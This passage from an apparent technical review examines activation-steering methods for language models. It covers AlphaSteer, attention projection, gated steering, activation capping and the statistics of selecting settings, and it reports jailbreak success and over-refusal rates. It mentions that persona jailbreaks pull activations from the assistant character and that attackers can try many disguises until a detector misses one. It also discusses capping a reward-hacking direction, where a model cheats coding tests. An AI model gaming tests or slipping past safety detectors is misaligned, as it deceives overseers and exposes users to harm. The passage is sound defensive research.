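| Qwen2.5 7B, unsteered | 20.6 | 97.2 | 67 | 96 |
| Refusal vector on everything | 100.0 | 71.6 | 2 | 1 |
| AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 95.6 | 65 | 95 |
| Gemma 2 9B, unsteered | 24.7 | 82.0 | 44 | 79 |
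| Refusal vector on everything | 99.4 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaSteer | 98.2 | 79.2 | 43 | 79 |

Each of the two mathematics columns is based on 100 questions, so differences of a few points between AlphaSteer and the unsteered model mean little. The difference between AlphaSteer and the uniform vector is far too large to be chance. Gemma answered 6% of XSTest requests with the uniform vector and 79% with AlphaSteer, with almost no loss of protection.

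For some attacks, a slightly lower steering strength gave much less protection. Against another kind of jailbreak, Llama refused 2% of requests at strength 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5, the strength used in the table.

The harmless sample determines what the method protects. When the researchers left all mathematics out of the sample, accuracy on MATH and GSM8K stayed within 4 points of the earlier results on all three models, so the other prompts evidently covered most of the directions used for mathematics. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies a null-space constraint to models that also take images, reports that usefulness rose steadily as the sample of harmless activations grew.

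Harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones are a harder test. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) evaluated four steering methods, including AlphaSteer, on harmless prompts that share their structure or key words with a request the model should refuse. Steered models could refuse many of these prompts even when their MMLU scores were nearly unchanged. The finding concerns the methods as a group, but one would expect this weakness in a null space estimated mostly from ordinary instructions. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports better trade-offs than AlphaSteer's on three models, with the widest gap on Qwen2.5 7B.

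### Protecting attention

Projection can also protect a particular computation inside the model. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) does this for attention with a method called key-orthogonal projection.

The attention part of each layer contains several units called heads. In each head, the current token position produces a vector called a query, and every position up to that point produces a vector called a key. The head scores position j by the dot product of the query q and the key kⱼ, divided by the square root of their dimension n. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to decide how much information to take from each position. Luo and colleagues steer by adding a vector r to the query, which changes the scores:

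change in score of position j = strength × (r · kⱼ) / √n

Adding the same amount to every attention score does not change the attention weights. Steering the query therefore works only by changing some scores more than others, which moves attention between tokens.

On ordinary tasks, an attention head typically gave 80% of its attention to fewer than 30 tokens out of about 250. Steering tended to move attention away from these focus tokens. When Luo and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards power-seeking on 100 GSM8K questions, accuracy fell from 75% to 53%, and in 11% of answers the model wrongly stated that the question lacked information. For example, one question gave the cost of a pizza delivery as 15 dollars, but the steered model replied that it was "not provided".

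They first tried an analogue of AlphaSteer's constraint, which removes the parts of r that change relative scores on ordinary tasks. It protected usefulness but largely eliminated the steering effect, even when it removed only enough directions to cover 20% of the variation among keys. The steering effect and the damage both came from moving attention.

Key-orthogonal projection is more selective. It prevents attention from moving between the focus tokens and the rest, but allows it to move within each group. For each head, the method takes many pairs of a focus key and a non-focus key, and finds the few directions that account for 90% of the squared differences between them. It projects these directions out of r only in the 20% of heads where steering would most disturb the balance between the two groups.

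The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model scored power-seeking from 1 to 4, and the other columns are percentages. IFBench tests instruction-following, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

| Version | Power-seeking | TruthfulQA | IFBench | ARC | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.83 | 46.1 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| Query steering | 2.55 | 66.1 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
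| Key-orthogonal projection | 2.51 | 65.9 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

Luo and colleagues report that their method keeps over 95% of the steering effect and loses under 10% of usefulness. The Llama figures support this. The average of the last four columns fell by 7% with their method and 55% with ordinary query steering, although GSM8K alone fell by 11% with their method. The method retained 94% of the gain over the unsteered model for power-seeking and 99% for TruthfulQA.

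The results for Gemma 9B are less favourable. Usefulness fell by 12%, and the retained effect depends on which of the paper's figures for ordinary query steering is used. In the main comparison, ordinary query steering has a power-seeking score of 1.93, below the 2.25 for key-orthogonal projection. In a separate test of the method's settings, it has a score of 2.61. Using that score and the unsteered model's 1.62, the projection kept only 64% of the gain.

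### Is the safety cost separable?

The subtitle of Li and Kasneci's paper calls the safety cost of steering vectors "separable and reducible". The attack success rates clearly show that the cost is reducible. "Separable" could mean that another vector has nearly the same effect and does less damage, or that the original vector is the sum of a useful part and a harmful part. The experiments establish the first claim for the vectors tested, but they are weaker evidence for the second because of how the repair works.

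Removing one direction and restoring the length can turn a steering vector into any vector of the same length that lies within 90 degrees of it. In the toy model at the start of this section, removing (0.6, 0.8) from (4, 3) leaves (1.12, −0.84), which becomes (4, −3) when its length is restored. This vector has the full effect on the trait and strengthens refusal by 3. Nothing in the original vector strengthened refusal, so the procedure added that effect. Constrained ablation is therefore a search over a very large set of vectors, and its success shows that the set contains a good one.

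An experiment without the limits shows how far the search can go. The table gives changes from unsteered Llama for the acceptance-of-correction vector at strength 1. Attack success and over-refusal are in percentage points, and the trait is scored from 0 to 10.

| Limits in force | Attack success | Trait | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +1.57 | +1.75 | −1.80 |
| Steering effect only | +0.21 | +1.50 | +13.20 |
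| Over-refusal only | −0.67 | −1.34 | +9.80 |
| Neither | −0.70 | −4.15 | +50.43 |

Without either limit, the procedure turned a vector for accepting correction into one that made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests. Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful component, "while separable", is tightly entangled with the steering effect and with appropriate refusals.

The paper's comparison of how many directions to remove has the same geometric problem. For power-seeking on Qwen 7B, removing one learned direction kept the trait gain at 1.11, while removing two cut it to 0.49. The paper infers that removing extra directions takes away useful components. But once the length is restored, the optimizer can reach exactly the same set of vectors whether one, two, four or eight directions are removed. The differences must come from where the optimizer stopped, so they can't show that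 the harm occupies a single dimension.

Reversing the strength gives another check. If effects are linear, deleting the harmful direction should bring the change in attack success to zero at both signs. Averaging Li and Kasneci's results over the three traits and all attacks gives these changes from the unsteered model, in percentage points:

| Model | Vector | Strength +1 | Strength −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
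| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | +10.5 | −7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Repaired | −8.8 | −15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | +11.0 | +3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Repaired | +0.7 | −0.8 |

Llama's repaired vectors behave as the separability claim predicts, with both changes close to zero, but Qwen's do not. In Qwen, the part of the effect that reverses with the sign (half the difference between the two strengths) shrank from about 9 points to 3, which deleting a shared direction would explain. But attack success also fell by about 12 points on average whether the repaired vector was added or subtracted. Removing a harmful component could therefore explain roughly 6 points of the 19-point improvement at strength +1, but not the other 13. Training used both signs and rewarded extra refusal at each, so it probably found a vector that makes Qwen more cautious with either sign.

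Developers would perhaps find it more useful to know how much of the intended effect they lose for each further gain in safety than to know whether two components exist. Li and Kasneci varied the limit on how much of the power-seeking vector's effect could be lost on Qwen 14B. The original vector raised the trait by 1.64 and attack success by 9.85 points. With the tightest limit, the trait gain was 1.52 and attack success was 2.74 points below the unsteered level, a 12.6-point improvement for a 7% loss of effect. Loosening the limit reduced attack success by only another 1.3 points and lowered the trait gain to 0.65.

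Luo and colleagues tested the two parts of a vector more directly by steering with each alone. They steered only the riskiest 20% of heads in Llama, at strength 4. Usefulness here is the average of HellaSwag and GSM8K, and the table shows changes from the unsteered model in points.

| Part of the vector | TruthfulQA | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | +8.4 | −29.1 |
| Part kept by the projection | +7.4 | −6.0 |
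| Part removed | +1.7 | −18.4 |
| Part removed, stretched to the length of the kept part | +6.2 | −44.7 |

The kept part produced 88% of the gain and 21% of the loss. The removed part also steered the model when the researchers scaled it up, but it caused severe damage. Both parts therefore carry some of the wanted effect and some of the damage, in very different proportions. This is good evidence that a better vector was available, but only in terms of usefulness, because Luo and colleagues didn't measure resistance to jailbreaks.

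The learned harmful directions also differ from vector to vector. For Li and Kasneci's three traits, the cosines between them ranged from 0.24 to 0.84. When the researchers averaged the three directions and removed the average from a flattery vector on Qwen 7B, the rise in attack success shrank from 10.6 points to 4.7. Removing a direction learned for the flattery vector itself brought attack success 5.5 points below the unsteered level. A developer who reuses one harmful direction for every vector therefore loses much of the benefit.

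None of the traits in these experiments was refusal itself, which makes separation easier. Let c be the cosine between the wanted direction and the harmful one. After removing the harmful direction and restoring the length, the share of the wanted effect that remains is

√(1 − c²)

The angle formula gives the gain available without affecting the other behaviour. Maskey and colleagues found that the cosine between the directions for over-refusal and refusal of harmful requests was 0.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.90 in Gemma 3 4B. If those directions are the ones that control the two behaviours, a developer who removed the shared part to avoid weakening refusal of harmful requests would keep 74% of the reduction in over-refusal in Llama and 44% in Gemma.

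At a cosine of 1, the wanted and unwanted parts have the same direction, so projection leaves a zero vector, which cannot be scaled back up. No fixed vector along that direction can keep the benefit and avoid the damage. AlphaSteer could still help, but only if harmful and harmless prompts produce activations it can separate. The strict version of attention protection came close to a cosine of 1.

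## Steering only the inputs that need it

When the wanted and unwanted effects of a vector lie along the same direction, a developer can still control which inputs receive it. Conditional steering multiplies the shift by a gate, a number that depends on the input or on the activation itself:

x′ = x + gate × strength × v

The simplest gate is 1 if a detector classifies the request as harmful and 0 otherwise. Young's geometric limit assumes that every input gets the same shift, which is no longer true with a gate. The trade-off then depends on how well the detector separates the inputs that need steering from the rest.

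Here is an invented example. Without steering, a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Steering every request raises these rates to 98% and 40%. Suppose a detector fires on 90% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, and its errors are random:

harmful refused = 0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 80% = 96.2%

harmless refused = 0.03 × 40% + 0.97 × 5% ≈ 6.1%

The developer keeps 90% of the safety gain with only 3% of the added over-refusal. Steering a random 90% of all requests would also reach 96.2%, but the model would refuse 36.5% of harmless requests.

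### Errors where steering matters most

A real detector's errors are unlikely to be random. It will tend to miss disguised harmful requests and flag harmless requests that sound alarming. The next table splits the same example into four groups, with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests in total. The overall rates are unchanged.

| Requests | Number | Refused without steering | Refused if all steered | Detector fires on |
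|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 800 | 760 | 796 | 800 |
| Disguised harmful | 200 | 40 | 184 | 100 |
| Ordinary harmless | 900 | 10 | 300 | 0 |
| Alarming but harmless | 100 | 40 | 100 | 30 |

If the detector's choices within each group are random, the model now refuses 908 harmful requests (90.8%), down from 96.2%. Of the 92 it still answers, 88 are disguised. Overall over-refusal is 6.8%, only slightly above 6.1%, but on alarming requests it rises from 40% to 58%, and a test on ordinary prompts would detect no side effect.

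In Goyal and Daumé's plot of activations, attaching a jailbreak moved harmful requests towards the harmless ones, which may explain why disguised requests are hard to detect. An attacker can also try many disguises and keep those the detector misses.

### On-off gates and adaptive strength

Lee and colleagues' *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2025) turns steering on only when the activation's similarity to a condition direction passes a threshold. AdaSteer (Zhao et al., 2025) varies the steering strength according to two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. In SafeSwitch (2025), a trained probe monitors the model's internal state and turns on refusal when it predicts an unsafe answer.

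*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares all three with its own method on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. All figures are percentages. BeaverTails is a set of harmful requests.

| Version | XSTest answered | MATH | GSM8K | BeaverTails refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unsteered | 93.6 | 31.8 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| On-off gate | 87.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 83.2 |
| AdaSteer | 94.4 | 31.2 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
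| SafeSwitch | 78.8 | 34.8 | 73.8 | 88.8 |
| ALTSTEER | 93.6 | 32.2 | 74.3 | 73.8 |
| Qwen, unsteered | 96.8 | 47.2 | 82.9 | 81.4 |
| On-off gate | 93.2 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 86.1 |
| AdaSteer | 90.4 | 13.6 | 7.4 | 80.2 |
| SafeSwitch | 74.4 | 43.6 | 82.1 | 90.2 |
| ALTSTEER | 95.2 | 48.0 | 83.2 | 82.1 |

The on-off gate and SafeSwitch failed on different harmless inputs. For Llama, a search selected layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25 as the settings at which the on-off gate best separated harmful from harmless prompts. The search didn't include mathematics questions. The gate classified many of them as harmful, and accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 75% to almost nothing, while the loss on XSTest was only six points. SafeSwitch barely reduced mathematics accuracy but lowered XSTest scores by 15 points in Llama and 22 in Qwen. A low false-alarm rate on one kind of harmless prompt is therefore weak evidence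 of a low rate on another.

AdaSteer did little harm to Llama, but the unsteered Qwen model scored better than the steered one on every measure. Kwon and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, so better tuning might have improved those methods' results. In the toxicity tests of *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, the on-off gate lowered MMLU by less than two points on each of three models. Those tests included only settings that kept at least 97% of the original MMLU score, which partly explains the small drops.

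A detector can also set the direction of the shift. *SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2025) steers the model towards refusal when a request looks harmful and away from refusal when it looks harmless. Its detector appends a positive reply such as "Sure" to the request, measures how the activation changes, and compares that change with the average change for known harmful requests.

On Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model that refused far too much, the method cut refusals of XSTest's harmless requests from 58% to 9%. On OKTest, another set of harmless questions containing alarming words, refusals fell from 54% to 0.3%. But when the method mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, it steers the model towards complying, whereas an on-off gate would have applied no steering. Refusals of XSTest's 200 harmful requests fell from 100% to 93.5%, so the model answered 13 more of them. On AdvBench, a set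 of plainly harmful requests, refusals fell by less than one percentage point.

### Safe alternatives in place of bare refusals

A refusal can still be useful if it explains the problem and suggests something safe. ALTSTEER is designed to produce such refusals with two vectors. The refusal vector is the average activation on harmful prompts that the model refuses minus the average on harmful prompts that it answers. Kwon and colleagues computed the alternative vector by prompting the model for explained refusals and one-sentence refusals of the same requests, taking the difference in activations, and projecting out the refusal vector.

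The balance between the two vectors changes as the model writes. At token i of a maximum of 512, the strengths are

refusal strength = r × (1 − √(i/512))

alternative strength = a × (1 + √(i/512))

For Llama, r is 1.5 and a is 1. By token 128, the refusal strength has halved to 0.75 and the alternative strength has risen to 1.5, so the answer should open with a refusal and continue with something helpful.

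The table gives results, in percent, over four sets of harmful requests. The last column is the product of the first two and gives the share of all harmful requests that received an alternative with unsafe content.

| Version | Answers with an alternative | Of these, unsafe | Unsafe alternatives among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unsteered | 24.5 | 8.6 | 2.1 |
| Llama, ALTSTEER | 74.6 | 18.0 | 13.4 |
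| Qwen, unsteered | 89.8 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen, ALTSTEER | 90.3 | 8.0 | 7.2 |

On Llama, safe alternatives rose from 22% to 61% of answers, a large gain in usefulness, but unsafe alternatives also rose, from about 2% to 13%. These figures exclude unsafe answers that offered no alternative, so they don't show how the total amount of harmful content changed. Qwen already offered alternatives most of the time, and the method barely improved it.

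Steering towards alternatives without the refusal vector was less safe, and 25% of the alternatives on Llama were unsafe. Starting with a refusal reduces the leakage of unsafe content but doesn't stop it.

ALTSTEER's gate computes the cosine between the refusal vector and the activation at the end of the prompt at every layer, and steers if the average is above zero. Kwon and colleagues compared this gate with two that each read a single layer. Their recall, precision and accuracy figures on Llama imply the firing rates below. The last two columns apply those rates to the invented model from the start of this section, assuming the gates' errors are random.

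| Layers read | Fires on harmful | Fires on harmless | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77% | 2% | 93.8% | 5.7% |
| Last | 89% | 9% | 96.0% | 8.1% |
| The steered layer | 90% | 20% | 96.3% | 12.1% |

None of these gates is better than another on both safety and over-refusal, so the developer faces the same trade-off when choosing a detector. Kwon and colleagues chose the average over all layers because the gate runs on every input and most real requests are harmless. On Qwen, the gate that used only the steered layer fired on almost every input.

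The gate's precision also depends on the share of requests that are harmful. About 39% of the prompts in this test were harmful, and 96% of the gate's firings on Llama were correct. If only 1% of requests were harmful, about 27% of its firings would be correct.

Another weakness of this gate as a defence is that it should fire most readily on requests the model was going to refuse anyway, because its refusal vector separates harmful prompts that the model refuses from those it answers. Consistent with this, ALTSTEER changed the refusal rate by no more than two points on any of the four harmful test sets, in either model. Its main effect is on how the model refuses.

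### Gates for each layer and token

The gates so far make one decision per request, but a long answer may need steering in some places and not in others. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, or DSAS, computes a gate between 0 and 1 for each token at each steered layer:

gate = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

The gate is a logistic regression. The researchers fit its parameters, w and b, on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, averaging the activations over each sentence because nobody had labelled which words made it toxic. They then multiply any existing steering shift by the gate.

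They varied the overall steering strength and plotted toxicity against MMLU and against perplexity on Wikipedia text. They call the results Pareto fronts, although each curve shows a single method at different strengths. The gated curve was better than the ungated one for three kinds of steering. The table compares contrastive activation addition with and without the gate, and with the on-off method. Each figure is the lowest toxicity, in percent, reached while perplexity rose by at most 5% and MMLU fell by at most 3% of its original value.

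| Model | Unsteered | Same shift on every token | With DSAS | On-off gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.1 |

DSAS's advantage over the on-off gate depends on which steering method it is combined with. On Qwen2.5 7B, DSAS with either of the other two methods left toxicity at 12.8% or more, higher than the on-off gate's 11.1%.

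The evidence for better trade-offs is good within this task. But Wikipedia sentences and exam questions look nothing like toxic prompts, so they should be easy for a detector to exclude from steering. Harmless text about abuse or slurs would be a harder test, closer to the alarming requests in the invented example.

A DSAS gate that can't distinguish the two kinds of text does limited damage, because its output stays near 0.5, which amounts to ordinary steering at half strength. When the researchers trained the gate and the shift together, the gate went to nearly 1 everywhere unless the training penalised changes to harmless text.

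Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, fixed the share of tokens that a method may steer and varied only which tokens it chose. Their simpler gate steers the tokens whose activations align least with the desired behaviour. A second gate adds a memory of recent tokens. If e is how far the current token falls short of a target alignment, the memory m and the probability of steering are

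m = (1 − β) × previous m + β × e

probability = base rate + k₁ × e + k₂ × m

with the probability kept between 0 and 1. Take β = 0.2. One token that falls short by 1 raises the memory from 0 to 0.2, while five such tokens in a row raise it to 0.67. A sustained drift therefore attracts more steering than a brief dip.

Eshraghi and colleagues tested both gates on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering the models to reduce toxicity and to induce fear or sadness. When only a few tokens could be steered, both gates changed behaviour two to three times as much as steering random tokens did. On the emotion tasks, the gate with memory achieved about 90% of the full effect by steering roughly half the tokens.

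They also measured side effects by steering Gemma against toxicity while it followed ordinary instructions. Two judge models compared each steered answer with the unsteered one. A figure above 50% means the judge preferred the steered answers.

| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Preferred by GPT-5 mini | Preferred by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – | – |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% | 44.9% |
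| Random half | 30.2 | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| Least aligned half | 24.5 | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| Half, using memory | 23.9 | 56.2% | 55.6% |

Choosing well which tokens to steer avoided nearly all the increase in perplexity. Memory made little difference here; it helped mainly when very few tokens could be steered.

The study didn't test refusal, so it is unclear whether this would help there. Toxicity and emotion are spread across a whole text, whereas a model's first few words often determine whether it refuses. Steering a fixed share of tokens also suits refusal poorly, because a harmless request needs no steering.

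### Activation capping

Activation capping shifts an activation only when it leaves a chosen range. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used it to stop chat models from drifting out of their usual character. They tested it on Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are larger than the models in most steering studies.

To find the Assistant Axis, researchers had each model play up to 275 roles, such as a ghost or a consultant, and averaged the activations for each role. The axis runs from the average of these roles to the average activation when the model answers as itself. Some jailbreaks work by giving the model a harmful character to play, which moves its activations away from the Assistant end.

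If v is the axis, with length 1, and τ is the threshold, capping computes

x′ = x + max(0, τ − x · v) × v

The "cap" τ is a minimum for how far an activation extends along the axis. With τ = 5, an activation that extends 3 units moves up by 2, and one that extends 7 units doesn't move. Because the size of the shift depends on the activation, the method doesn't need a separate detector to choose which inputs to steer.

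Lu and colleagues chose the threshold and the layers by grid search. For the threshold, they tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of positions along the axis in a large set of earlier answers. They capped blocks of 4, 8 or 16 neighbouring layers in Qwen and 8, 16 or 24 in Llama, centred at different depths. For each setting, they measured the percentage reduction in harmful answers to 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a character. They also summed the percentage changes on four benchmarks: IFEval, GSM8K, MMLU Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence.

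The best settings used the 25th percentile in both models, at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on the benchmarks, and some settings improved scores slightly. Anthropic reports a reduction of roughly 50% in its summary of the research.

This is strong evidence that a large safety gain need not lower capability scores, even in a 70-billion-parameter model. But many attacks still succeed. Without capping, these jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time in the three models Lu and colleagues studied, and a 60% cut leaves 26% to 35%. They also chose the settings using the same jailbreak and benchmark results they report, which tends to favour settings that scored well by chance.

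The four benchmarks mostly leave out the harmless requests that capping is most likely to affect. Lu and colleagues found that requests to write in a particular voice, emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature all moved activations away from the Assistant end. A novelist who asks for a villain's monologue may therefore trigger the same correction as a jailbreak. EQ-Bench covers some of these kinds of requests, but none of the benchmarks measures creative writing or over-refusal.

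Capping may also act more often than Anthropic suggests when it describes the method as a light intervention that leaves most behaviour untouched. The threshold, the 25th percentile, is roughly where the average Assistant answer lies, so a sizeable share of ordinary answers probably falls below it and gets at least a small shift.

The normal range also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured where Qwen3 32B's ordinary answers lie along the English axis in 31 languages. Only English had an average above the English threshold. Capping would shift the average activation in the other 30, most of all in the languages with the least text on the web. Yoo and colleagues didn't apply capping, so its effect on answers in those languages is unknown, but they suggest a separate threshold for each language.

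The same operation can set an upper limit on a behaviour. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) capped Qwen3.5 27B's activations along a direction for reward hacking, here meaning passing a coding test by cheating. They report that this significantly reduced cheating without a comparable loss of coherence or capability.

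The vector for passages where the model decided to cheat had a cosine of 0.35 with the vector for passages where it declined to, perhaps because both mark the moment of decision. Meek and colleagues built their direction by subtracting one vector from the other to remove the common part. A cap on the cheating vector alone could also have affected the model's decisions to be honest.

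## Whether a measured frontier holds on new data and other tasks

The results for activation capping and the six best Gemma settings come from the same data used to select those settings, so they are probably partly due to luck. A setting may no longer be on the frontier when tested on new prompts, and it may behave differently on another kind of task.

Raj designed an experiment to address this problem, with seven behaviours and four chat models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

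### Choosing a setting and freezing it

Raj divided the examples of each behaviour into three parts. For refusal, 275 examples went into making the steering vector, 92 into choosing how to use it and 91 into the final test. The procedure had four steps:

1. Choose the layer. Raj added the vector at every layer, at strengths 1 and −1, and found the layer where the two results differed most. Raj then tried nine strengths from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around it and kept the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions.
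2. Choose the strength. At that layer, Raj measured accuracy on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, discarded every strength that broke the capability limit, and took the one with the largest behavioural gain from the rest.
3. Freeze the layer and strength.
4. Test the frozen setting on new behavioural examples and new capability questions. A failure never led to another choice.

The capability limit applies to a cautious estimate of the loss. For each capability test, Raj resampled the questions 10,000 times to see how much the change in accuracy could vary by chance, and took a lower confidence bound from the results. A strength passes if

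lowest of the three lower bounds ≥ −limit

If accuracy may fall by at most 3 points, a setting that lowers it by 1 point with a lower bound of −2.4 passes, while one that lowers it by 2 points with a lower bound of −3.4 fails because the bound is past the limit.

Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions give 56 choices of setting for each limit on capability loss. A frozen setting passed if the new data confirmed both a behavioural gain and a capability loss within that limit.

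| Capability limit | No steering chosen | Steering chosen | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 (77%) |

The behavioural gains barely changed on new data, averaging 12.4 percentage points compared with 12.5 on the data used to choose the settings. At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings kept their gain, so nearly all the failures came from the capability tests. Results also differed by model, although the counts are small. At the 1-point limit, four of Mistral's five settings held up and none of Llama 2's three did, but at the 3-point limit Mistral had the lowest rate, at 8 of 14.

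Raj chose the layer without looking at capability, which can hide better settings. Suppose layer 13 can raise refusal by 20 points, but only by 8 once the strength is lowered to stay within the limit. Layer 15 can raise refusal by at most 15 points, but by 12 within the limit. The procedure would pick layer 13 and report a gain of 8. Raj's results are therefore an inner estimate of the frontier. Apart from measurement error, a developer can reach every point in this estimate, but other combinations of layer and strength may do better.

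### Settings that were only lucky

Suppose four steering strengths all lower accuracy by exactly 1 point, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard error of 0.6 points. The strength with the smallest measured loss will appear to lose only about 0.4 points on average, but on new questions it will lose 1 point on average. This selection bias grows with the number of settings a researcher compares.

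A capability limit has a similar effect, because settings with lucky results are more likely to pass. Raj's behavioural gains were large compared with the noise, so they hardly shrank. The capability changes were small, so luck had more influence on which settings passed.

Selection bias can also change which settings are on the frontier. The first results in the table are real results for the four Gemma settings at strength 10 that no other setting dominated. The second results are invented. Each pair gives the number of harmful prompts refused, then the number of harmless prompts refused.

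| Setting | First prompts | New prompts (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94, 20 | 95, 21 |
| B | 95, 22 | 94, 24 |
| C | 96, 24 | 96, 23 |
| D | 97, 27 | 95, 28 |

On the new prompts, A and C each dominate both B and D. But a developer who had only the first results could easily have picked B or D. Reporting only the frontier formed by A and C would therefore overstate how well that developer did.

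*Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) proposes reporting two frontiers to deal with this. The optimistic frontier contains the chosen settings that no other chosen setting dominates on the new data, here A and C. The pessimistic frontier contains those that dominate no other chosen setting, here B and D. The difference between their hypervolumes measures how much a developer could lose by trusting the first results.

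They tried this by tuning a random forest, a standard prediction method, on credit data for two kinds of accuracy. When they increased the number of tested configurations from 200 to 500, the hypervolume on the data used for choosing rose from 0.643 to 0.656, but the pessimistic hypervolume on new data fell from 0.606 to 0.572. Nobody appears to have reported both frontiers for steering, but a sweep over thousands of vectors, layers and strengths gives at least as many chances for lucky results.

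### Limits that a harmless setting can fail

Lower confidence bounds protect against lucky settings, but they can also reject settings that do no damage. If steering changes a share s of n answers, and as many become right as become wrong, accuracy stays the same on average. The standard error of the measured change is then

√(s/n)

If steering changes 5% of 1,500 answers, the standard error of the measured accuracy change is √(0.05/1,500) ≈ 0.0058, or about 0.6 percentage points. The lower end of a 95% interval is then about 1.1 points below the measured change, so a harmless setting would fail a 1-point limit even if its measured accuracy didn't move. To pass, it would need to gain at least 0.13 points by chance, which happens about 41% of the time.

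Raj required a pass on all three capability tests, which had 1,500, 1,172 and 1,500 new questions. If the tests' errors are independent, a harmless setting that changes 5% of answers has only a 6% chance of passing all three at a limit of 1 point, but a chance above 99% at a limit of 3 points. A gentler setting that changes 1% of answers would pass all three at the 1-point limit about 88% of the time.

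The observed survival rate of 38% lies between 6% and 88%, so it is compatible with settings that did no harm and with settings that did real damage. Raj acknowledges that strict bounds may account for some of the failures at this limit. The rise from 38% to 73% at the 3-point limit is therefore weak evidence that steering usually reduces capability by 1 to 3 points.

Using more questions would help. A single test needs about 6,500 to give a harmless setting that changes 5% of answers a 95% chance of passing a 1-point limit. A researcher can also report three outcomes instead of two. On the new data, the setting meets the limit if the whole interval lies above −1 point and breaks it if the whole interval lies below −1 point. If the interval includes −1 point, the result is inconclusive.

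### Testing many settings at once

A 95% bound on one setting does not give 95% confidence in a whole list. If a researcher tests 44 settings that all slightly exceed a limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing by mistake, about two will pass.

The simplest correction divides the 5% among the tests, which leaves about 0.1% for each of 44. This keeps the chance of any mistake below 5%, but it makes every test so strict that many good settings fail. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, lose less statistical power by testing fewer settings in a planned order. They use the first half of the data to find the frontier and rank its settings by how safely each appears to meet all the limits. They then test the settings in that order on the second half, each at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure.

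Each test can use the full 5% because the procedure stops at the first failure. The procedure makes a mistake only if it passes a setting that breaks a limit. To do that, it must pass the first such setting in the order, which has at most a 5% chance of passing. When there are several limits, a setting must pass the test for every one.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues used this procedure to speed up language models by skipping layers, attention heads and input tokens while keeping accuracy within set limits. It would also work for choosing steering strengths and layers. However, its guarantee covers only new data of the same kind as the test data, so it would not extend to a jailbreak missing from the test data.

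### Costs outside the protected tests

Settings that stay within a limit on one capability measure can still worsen performance on others. Raj evaluated the settings chosen under the 3-point limit on two further tests that had not been used to choose them. Accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell by an average of 10.24 points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.63%.

The GSM8K figure is imprecise because Raj used only 64 questions. If steering changes a fifth of 64 answers, the standard error is about 5.6 points, so a 10-point loss in a single condition could be due to chance. The loss was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 conditions. Averaging over conditions removes some noise, but the conditions are not independent tests because all 56 used the same questions. The perplexity figure is based on 32,768 tokens per model and is more reliable.

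One plausible reason for a larger loss on GSM8K is that its word problems require several written steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result. In the three protected tests, the model only picks among given answers. If a model gets each of five steps right 97% of the time, it solves 86% of problems. If steering lowers per-step accuracy to 95%, the model solves 77%.

None of the tests included jailbreaks, which was where Goyal and Daumé found the largest losses.

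### Comparing a vector with random ones

To rule out general disturbance as the cause of the behavioural gains, Raj compared each of the 109 distinct frozen settings with three kinds of control vector, 20 of each kind:

- Random vectors of the same length.
- Shuffled vectors, made from the same pairs of examples after swapping the "with" and "without" labels in a random half of the pairs, on average.
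- Random vectors scaled to change the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount as the real vector.

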